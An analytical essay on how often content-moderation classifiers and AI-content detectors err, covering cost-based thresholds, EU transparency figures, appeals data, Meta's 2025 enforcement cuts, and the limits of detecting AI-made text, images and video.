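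Low precision does less damage when a person checks the flags. The classifier in the table flags 10,890 of a million posts, and 8.3% of the flagged posts are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all posts. Reviewers who decided correctly 95% of the time, on harmful and harmless posts alike, would confirm 855 of the harmful posts and about 500 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise from 8.3% to 63%, but more than a third of removals would still be wrong.

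### Measuring what the classifier missed

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because the platform only has to sample the posts it acted on and label them again. Recall is harder to estimate, because it also depends on the harmful posts that nobody flagged. A random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about ten harmful ones, and the classifier in the table would have missed one of them.

Pinterest avoids this problem by sampling unevenly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gives posts with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of being picked. The sample then contains many more violations than an even sample would, and Pinterest keeps the estimate unbiased by giving less weight to posts that were more likely to be picked. A language model labels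 the sampled posts, after Pinterest has checked its labels against the majority votes of three people.

But the labelling model has a false positive rate too. The share of posts it calls violations is

Measured prevalence = r·π + f·(1 − π)

At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of just 0.1% roughly doubles the measured prevalence, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. A platform that knows r and f can solve the equation for π, but it needs a very accurate value of f. The classifier in the table flags 1.089% of posts, and with the correct f of 1%, the equation gives the true prevalence of 0.1%. With f set at 0.9%, it would give 0.21%, more than twice the true prevalence.

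### The price of each mistake

Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong flags and more misses. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which covers AI-written text, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that whoever sets the policy should first cap the false positive rate, at 0.5% for instance, and then adjust the threshold to meet the cap. For the rare harm in the table, a 0.5% cap would still allow 4,995 wrong flags alongside 900 right ones.

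Another way to choose is to put a cost on each mistake. Let P be the probability that a post is harmful, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless post and C_FN the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P)·C_FP, because the mistake happens only if the post is harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of P·C_FN. The platform should therefore act when

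P·C_FN > (1 − P)·C_FP

which rearranges to

P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule in a general form. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to express the harm in dollars. If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold for removal is 0.9. If wrongly withholding a creator's pay is only as bad as a miss, the threshold for withholding it is 0.5. A post with a 70% chance of being harmful should then stay up but earn nothing. This is the main argument for using milder sanctions when the evidence of harm is weak.

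The argument has a gap, because the rule assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. Early removal nearly does, but withholding pay leaves the post up and prevents harm mainly by discouraging later posts. If an action prevents only an amount B of the harm, then B replaces C_FN and the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + B). If withholding pay prevents a fifth of the harm that removal would, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold is 0.91, slightly higher than the threshold for removal. A milder sanction can rest on a weaker signal only if it reduces the harm to innocent posters by a larger proportion than it reduces the amount of harm prevented.

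By the same reasoning, the threshold for sending a post to a reviewer is very low. If a review costs a twentieth as much as a miss, and the reviewer decides correctly, review is worthwhile whenever P is above 5%. The average flagged post in the table, at 8.3%, is above that threshold. At the other extreme, *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested costs for a wrong flag from 1 to 50 times the cost of a miss. When a wrong flag cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, and the model no longer distinguished vandalism from honest edits.

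### A score is not a probability

The rule requires a true probability, which classifiers often don't provide. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, warns that the cost ratio gives the right threshold only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. In a calibrated model, nine in ten of the posts scored at 0.9 are harmful.

Training data usually don't meet the second condition. To get enough harmful examples, engineers may train on a set that is half harmful, and Elkan shows how to correct the scores if only the base rate differs. A score of 0.9 on the balanced set means odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where one post in a thousand is harmful, the correction divides those odds by 999, so the true probability is about 0.9%. To be 90% sure, the platform would need a score of about 0.9999. Elkan also notes that some classifiers rank examples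 well even when their probabilities are far too extreme, so it can be better to find the threshold by testing than by formula.

Language models that reason before answering have a related fault. Liu and colleagues found that their scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model gives it. Moving the threshold then has little effect. On one of Meta's moderation tasks, recall was only 5% at 90% precision. The researchers then had the model give a first answer, work through some narrower questions, such as whether the post contained a link, and answer again. Recall at the same precision rose to 59%.

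### Whose costs, and whose errors

Even with perfect probabilities, someone has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake. A wrong removal hurts the poster, and a miss hurts viewers or somebody who may not use the platform at all. For intimate images, Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* tells providers to consider the effect of a miss on the person in the picture. A platform that counted only its own losses, such as advertising revenue and bad press, would get a threshold that suited itself.

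Mistakes are also unevenly spread across users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who posts fifty times a month has about a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. People who write in a dialect or joke about violence will be wrongly flagged more often. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that, according to Meta employees, the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One threshold for everybody can minimise the total harm from errors while that harm keeps falling on the same few users.

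Harms also differ in severity, so it makes little sense to weight all misses equally. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, so it may be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. For a post, the harm from a miss grows with the harm per view and the number of views still to come. Meta's review queue roughly follows this logic, since multiplying severity, virality and likelihood gives the expected harm of leaving a post up. The logic is less helpful for harmless posts that go viral, because removing one by mistake harms a large audience as well as its author.

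The hardest objection to counting errors this way is that the table assumes each post is either harmful or harmless. That is nearly true for a copy of a known abuse image, but many rules are open to interpretation. Willner recalled that when Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its policy told moderators to remove anything else "sexually explicit", and they began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands, which was correct by their reading of the rule.

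Platforms settle such cases by vote. Meta's *Precision* describes a check in which two people may label the same sampled post and a third breaks any tie. If 60% of trained reviewers would call a post a violation, a majority of three independent reviewers would do so about 65% of the time, so its removal would count as a mistake roughly a third of the time. Pinterest's experts find that most false positives in its measurements are borderline posts like this, and few are plainly innocent.

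Reviewer training can also change which posts are labeled as violations. Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples and to changes in how they work. For borderline posts, P in the cost rule is the chance that this platform's reviewers, as trained that quarter, would call the post a violation.

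## How often moderation classifiers are wrong on large platforms

Since July 2025, transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act have had to follow a common template that includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first batch of these reports from eight large social networks, covering the second half of 2025. The companies calculated the figures themselves.

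### What eight platforms reported

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
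| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

The last column follows from the other three, because misses and wrong flags together make up 1 − accuracy. With π for prevalence among the posts in the test and r for recall, that gives

π = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2r + r/precision)

Accuracy is the least useful column, as it usually is when harms are rare. Facebook's accuracy is 1.00, although it misses 48% of violations, and YouTube's is 0.989, although its classifier found three of every 2,000 violations.

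Recall looks more useful, but the platforms seem to have measured it on very different sets of posts. Based on TikTok's figures, about 96% of the posts in its test broke the rules. TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploaded videos worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, so it can't have tested a random sample of uploads. It probably tested posts that its systems or users had already flagged. If so, a recall of 0.938 means that automation caught 94% of the violations among flagged posts, and it leaves out every violation that nobody noticed. The same goes for X and Pinterest. Facebook and Instagram seem to have tested something much closer to ordinary uploads, so their low recall may reflect a harder test rather than worse classifiers.

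Facebook's recall of 0.52 is therefore probably the most informative of the nine figures. In the hypothetical example of the ten-cent post, a poster who lost $10 each time they were caught would stop posting at a detection rate of 0.55. Facebook's automated detection falls just short of that rate, not counting the posts that users report.

Snapchat reported precision of 0.94, recall of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.84. These figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.89. Snapchat must have used different samples for different figures or defined accuracy in a nonstandard way.

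YouTube's recall is also hard to believe because it implies an implausible number of violations. The company reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If only a quarter of them were correct automated removals, a recall of 0.0015 would imply five billion violations in the EU over that period. The recall figure probably covers only part of YouTube's moderation.

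Definitions also change within one company. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. TikTok's accuracy under the template was 91.8% for the second half. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok counted comments for the first time in the second half, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, which is the precision figure in the table. The drop in accuracy may only reflect a change in what TikTok measured.

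The Act also calls for the figures in each of the EU's 24 official languages, because a classifier can have a good average and still fail in one language, such as Slovak. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead.

The reports also don't match the public database in which platforms must record every moderation decision. YouTube's database entries show about 170,000 own-initiative actions against user content, compared with 30 million in its report. X reported no automation in nearly all its entries, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues advise cross-checking any of these data before drawing comparisons from them.

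Newer reports, covering the first half of 2026, came out in August. Social Media Today's (2026) article on TikTok gives volumes and staffing but no precision or recall. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them by automation without human review. If TikTok's precision stayed at 0.976, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were mistakes.

X's recall of 0.987 also seems inconsistent with an outside test. Researchers from Science Feedback and Alliance4Europe flagged 125 posts of illegal Russian content to X, which removed one, according to The Brussels Times' *Musk's platform X defies EU laws, permits 99% of illegal Russian content*. A campaign group, WeMove Europe, commissioned the research, and 125 posts of one kind can't show how well X moderates content overall. But X could leave nearly all of these posts up and still have high recall by its own standards,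 because a platform doesn't count a post as a miss if it doesn't treat it as a violation.

### One removal in ten

Meta also publishes worldwide precision figures, which first appeared in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, Meta put them at around 91% and 92%. This means roughly one in eleven removals on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram is a mistake.

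In the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 1% of the content users produced, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong. This fits with the company's claim that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content.

Neither percentage gives the number of posts Meta removed by mistake, and Meta reports total content only as "hundreds of billions" of pieces a quarter. A ceiling of 0.1% allows 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion pieces, or several hundred million a quarter. The true number is lower by an unknown amount, since Meta reports both percentages as "less than" a given figure.

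According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU in the first half of 2025. Users appealed 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, a count that includes only mistakes it admitted after a complaint. If Facebook's worldwide precision of about 90% held in the EU, 2.4 million of the removals were wrong, and appeals corrected a third of them. If the EU figure of 0.96 held, 950,000 were wrong, and appeals corrected about four fifths. These are rough estimates, because both precision figures come from later months and the restored items include some that Facebook removed before January.

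The two precision figures differ widely. On Instagram, the EU template implies that 3% of automated flags were wrong in the second half of 2025, while the worldwide series implies that up to 13% of all removals were wrong in the third quarter. The worldwide figure includes human decisions and many more languages, which may explain some of the gap. Errors can also rise temporarily. Meta says a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

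### Who appeals

Users of all online platforms in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal.

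Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If 30% of the wronged users appeal and 3% of the others do, the platform receives 57 appeals, 30 of them justified. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 53% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong, and the 70 errors that nobody appealed remain uncorrected. When wronged users appeal more often than others, the reversal rate therefore overstates how often the platform errs, and the number of reversals leaves out errors that were never appealed.

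In a report from before the common template, X represented its "possible rate of error" only by the number of appeals and the number that succeeded. Meta publishes the share of automated actions that it later reverses, but warns that it sometimes restores posts that were not removed in error and that some errors never lead to a restored post. For Facebook and Instagram together, the share was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Every language's rate is above the combined rate, so the 4.1% must include large numbers of actions that the language figures leave out.

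Appeals are more useful for comparing kinds of post on one platform. When users appealed, Facebook restored 55% of posts removed for nudity, 17% of those removed for bullying and 12% of those removed for hateful conduct. Automation made 94% of the nudity removals and only 15% of the bullying ones, which is consistent with automated removals being wrong more often. Spam fits this pattern less well, since automation made more than 99% of spam removals but only 27% of appeals succeeded. Appeals against removals under cybersecurity rules succeeded 94% of the time, apparently because Facebook corrected a faulty rule in bulk.

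In the same six months, Facebook restricted earnings on 893,650 items in the EU, all of them automatically. Owners appealed 52,535 of these restrictions, and Facebook lifted 36% of those, compared with 35% for removed posts.

Users who lose an appeal, or don't trust the platform to judge itself, can take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions in that period and overturned the platform in 59% of the roughly 2,900 cases in which its staff could view the content. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. When people had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up, the centre overturned the platform in 70% of cases (1,006 of 1,433). The rate was highest for TikTok at 83%, followed by Instagram at 74%, Facebook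 at 61% and YouTube at 58%.

Davies (2026), in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, wrote that the platforms were "systematically failing" to enforce their hate speech policies. The centre's cases can't show how often they fail, because three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of those it reviewed. Such groups work to find hate speech and have every reason to submit the clearest examples. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist comments from a single Champions League match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys, and the centre overturned Meta's decisions on all 20 it had reviewed. In disputes over misinformation left online, it overturned the platform in only 31% of cases.

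The hate speech figure covers only posts that people had reported and the platforms had left up, not posts that a classifier overlooked. An independent reviewer found that 1,006 of these 1,433 posts broke the platforms' own rules. By comparison, when people who had reported a post in the EU in early 2025 asked Facebook to look again, it reversed its decision about 10% of the time.

Platforms also influence which cases the centre can review, because they have to send it the content. They failed to do so in more than 7,000 cases, and the centre then decided for the user by default. Account bans are the worst affected. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in 35% of those. On this evidence, most bans aren't mistakes, but hardly anyone outside the companies can check. The European Commission has also preliminarily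 found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If appealing is hard, fewer mistakes will show up as reversals.

### The January 2025 cut

In January 2025 Meta scaled back the automated systems that searched Facebook and Instagram for threats, hate and harassment, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". The change serves as a rough natural experiment, because a platform that flags less should make fewer wrongful removals and miss more violations. Meta automatically removed 35 million items in the six months before the cut and 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Meta expected user reports to replace some of the automated detection, and they rose from 3 million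 to 3.5 million.

Meta says mistakes in the United States fell in each of the next three quarters, but they would have fallen even if its classifiers had not improved, because it was removing half as much. If precision had stayed at 90%, wrongful removals would have dropped from 3.5 million to 1.7 million, and correct removals from 31.5 million to 15.5 million. To know whether Meta cut wrongful removals by a larger share than correct ones, one would have to compare precision before and after, and Meta published no worldwide precision figure until the third quarter of 2025.

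Meta reported that prevalence stayed level in most categories, with exceptions. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook, where Meta had cut automated enforcement. The company attributed these rises largely to reviewer training, as it did Instagram's rise in nudity the following quarter. Violent and graphic content on Facebook then fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth quarter, which Meta credited to adjustments in its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it was back at 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Each explanation may be correct, but Meta attributes the falls to its systems and the rises to other causes, and outsiders have no access to the samples.

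The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly eight million Facebook comments that had stayed online from the six months before the change and the six months after. The comments were aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The group used two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to sort them. Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). The group reported that threats had quadrupled, and they rose against lawmakers of both parties, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

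Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so dividing by the number of comments changes the result a lot. Meta had stopped limiting political posts and begun recommending them, so more people were arguing under lawmakers' posts.

| | Before | After | Change in count | Per 1,000 comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.8 and 1.4 |
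| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 4.3 times | 3.1 and 5.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 7.1 and 7.1 |

Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, while the rate of harassment didn't change. Even if the abusive share of comments had stayed the same, the extra traffic would have produced about two thirds of the increase in abuse. This doesn't help a lawmaker who receives four times as many threats, but it matters for judging classifiers, because most of the rise seems to come from Meta's decision to spread political posts more widely.

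Even the factor of 1.7 may not be due to weaker enforcement. The earlier period included a presidential election and the later one the first months of a new administration, and the study had no comparison group on a platform that kept its systems running. The researchers also checked the study's labels by hand and found them about 79% accurate. That figure can't apply to all comments, because a tool that mislabelled a fifth of the harmless ones would have flagged over a million of them, so it probably describes a smaller sample or only the flagged comments. If the researchers gathered both sets of comments at once, Meta and the commenters had more time to delete the older ones, which could exaggerate the rise.

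The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, did a similar count on 337,763 comments left on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). JNS reports that antisemitic comments averaged 6.5 a day until 4 February and 29.9 a day afterwards. The league attributes the rise to Meta's changes, but Meta had announced them four weeks before 4 February. The sudden jump could easily come from the news that day, when President Trump, alongside Israel's prime minister, proposed that the United States take over Gaza.

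Meta disputes the Center for Countering Digital Hate's conclusions and says that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Meta's figure covers views across the whole platform, and comments on 100 politicians' pages are a tiny part of those. It also includes only content that breaks Meta's rules, which Meta loosened in the same month, so slurs that the new rules allow are in the Center's count but not in Meta's. The Center is asking supporters to press Mark Zuckerberg to restore the old protections, so it has a stake in its number, as Meta does in its own.

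The evidence suggests that halving automated removals left more threats and hate in at least one exposed place, though probably less than twice as much after adjusting for traffic. It surely also spared some harmless posts, but nobody outside Meta can say how many.

### Language models in place of reviewers

Human review is meant to catch classifier errors, but Meta has already moved half of its review requests to language models. It aims to have them handle 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by heise online. Meta's reported number of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March to 5,900 in August, according to Social Media Today (2026). TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

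Meta's internal tests reportedly found that language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. In December 2025 the company said that a recent model had beaten its existing automation and human review at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. These gains are modest. If 10% of decisions were wrong before, a 13% reduction would leave 8.7% wrong. Finding 10% more violations would raise the Facebook recall of 0.52 to 0.57, if the gain carried over from review to the first automated pass.

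Employees told the Financial Times that Meta was introducing the models too quickly, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked good measures of their performance. Meta rejects this and denies that it aims to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Neither side has released the test data. Meta trained the models partly on human decisions in appeals, which are weighted towards posts whose owners felt wronged, so this part of the training data will include few of the mistakes that nobody contested.

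Replacing human reviewers with models also changes how errors cluster. Tired reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so the majority vote that Meta uses to check its labels cancels some of them out. A single model tends to make the same mistake on every similar post, so running it three times and taking the majority helps much less.

The sharpest improvement Meta has reported since the switch is in nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 it also announced that it would use AI to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If the second-quarter nudity figure came from the new method, the change in measurement may explain part of the fall. A language model that misses a certain kind of image when enforcing the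 rules is likely to miss it again when labeling the sample, and the prevalence figure would then leave those posts out.

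## How well detectors tell AI-made content from human work

The error rates above are for moderation classifiers. A platform that wants to label AI-made posts, or stop paying for them, needs to know whether AI made a post, and how accurately detectors can tell depends heavily on the medium. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on long passages of English, but published video detectors do little better than guessing once a clip has been reposted a few times.

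A platform has three ways to find out whether AI made a post. It can run a statistical detector, which is a model trained on AI-made and human work that scores how closely a new file resembles each. It can look for a watermark or metadata tag added by the generator. Or it can ask the poster. A statistical detector works on any file, at least in principle. A watermark or tag helps only if the generator added one and it is still in the file, and asking helps only if the poster tells the truth.

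### Text, from 2023 to 2026

Early text detectors performed poorly. A much-cited 2023 paper tested 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). After an AI model polished the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. The detectors had apparently been reacting to plain vocabulary, which the AI model removed.

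Jabarian and Imas tested newer tools in August 2025. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same subject and at about the same length. The study tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one, RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the much older GPT-2.

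With the best threshold for each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas picked the thresholds on the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a platform can't know the best threshold in advance for unlabelled posts. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages Claude Opus 4 wrote.

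The more useful test caps false positives at the level Jabarian and Imas recommend and measures how much AI text the detectors still miss. The ranges cover the four AI models.

| Detector | AI text missed, false positives capped at 0.5% | Capped at 1% | Capped at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
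| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero is useless in the first column and good in the second because its scores are nearly all-or-nothing. It flagged the same 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. A platform that set its cap on false positives slightly too low would have concluded that the product didn't work.

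Jabarian and Imas also tested a false positive cap of 0.01%, under which Pangram missed only 1% to 2% of AI passages. The corpus is too small to verify a false positive rate that low, since one wrong flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. Even zero wrong flags would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.15%, or 1,500 wrong flags per million human posts.

Social media posts are also shorter than most of this corpus. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero missed 12% to 20% of the reviews by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini. Pangram missed at most 7% of those and wrongly flagged 2.5% of short restaurant reviews as AI-generated. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these short passages.

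These results still hold for newer language models when they write from a short prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, ran June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short prompt, each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

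The bias against non-native writers has become harder to characterize. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared the scores that 13 detectors gave 135,389 documents from a professional academic editing service before and after editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, although the author and content were the same. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

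Jabarian and Imas and Epoch AI both compared wholly human text with wholly AI text, but much writing now mixes the two. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the writers probably did use AI, so nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue that there is no agreed definition of the text detectors are supposed to find. People may use a language model to translate, shorten or correct a text, while detectors are mostly trained on the output of plain prompts. They conclude that a detector's score should serve as a reference and not settle a case. That seems right for a disputed essay or a single post, but it is a weaker argument against using detectors on accounts that upload dozens of wholly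 generated posts a day, which are easier to identify.

### A limit on any detector

Some researchers think the good results can't last. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any possible detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text, which is the largest difference any yes-or-no test can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are identical and 1 if no text could belong to both.

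By that definition, a detector with false positive rate f has a recall of at most f + TV. Plotting the highest possible recall against f, from 0 to 1, gives a line that starts at TV, rises until it reaches 1 and stays there. The area under it is the best possible AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

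The theorem is sound, but it limits detectors only when TV is small, and a detector can be good only if TV is large. Pangram caught at least 99.65% of the AI passages with false positives at 0.5%, so TV was at least 0.99 on that corpus, if the corpus is representative. The main dispute is over the assumption that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with a toy language and with four sizes of GPT-2, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups so that they could estimate TV. In both cases the larger models came closer to the original text. Epoch AI's plain-prompt results suggest that commercial chatbots haven't followed this trend so far, perhaps because their makers don't train them to write like a random person. The imitation results suggest that chatbots can come somewhat closer to human writing when a user asks.

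TV also depends on how much text there is. "Congratulations, you both look lovely" could come from anyone. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, built their reply on this. If TV for one post is δ, then the number of posts that the best detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving δ means four times as many posts, but some number is always enough unless the two kinds of text are exactly alike.

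Suppose the only clue is that 60% of AI-written comments end with a full stop, compared with 40% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a single comment is very weak evidence of whether AI wrote it. But if a platform has 100 comments from an account and flags the account when at least 52 end with a full stop, it catches about 96% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 1% of human ones.

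*Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that joining an author's separate posts improves detection in practice, even when they don't read as one text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector, already in use on at least one platform, that scores every post with more than 500 views, which amounts to millions of posts a day, and adds up the results for each creator before the platform demotes anyone.

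The proof in the reply treats an account's comments as independent draws from human writing in general, but they come from one person. In the full-stop example, someone who ends every comment with a full stop scores 100 out of 100, and more comments only make the platform more confident in its mistake. Pooling posts removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones, including any bias against a dialect or a learner's English. Pooling also requires a posting history, and someone with forty throwaway accounts may never post 100 times from any of them.

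### Images, video and music after people have shared them

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image detectors work on fakes that people have actually circulated. It contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, found through news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One of the fakes was a real photograph edited to remove two parked vehicles, which was reportedly submitted as proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard.

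Ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One of them averages 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on AI images and on photographs) on older benchmarks but scored 61% in this test. General-purpose AI models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. If one news image in a hundred were AI-made, only about 28% of the images it flagged would be AI-made.

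These models also use knowledge that isn't in the image. Shown a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 rejected it partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. For 126 images that had circulated inside a screenshot or collage, Gemini caught 78% with the surrounding post and 60% with only the picture. A platform can legitimately use the surrounding post, but the advantage disappears if someone reposts the image with a different caption. The collection also excludes fakes that nobody has exposed, so the recall figures could be too high.

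Detectors do worse on video. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, compressed 10,000 clips, 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited, between one and twenty times, the way six platforms compress uploads. None of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate. The AUROC of WaveRep, one of the strongest, fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds because compression erases the faint traces it relies on. The AUROC of another detector, Skyra-RL, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression because the generators and subjects were new to it. When 225 volunteers, 13 of them AI specialists, sorted 22 clips, they did only as well as if they had called every clip fake.

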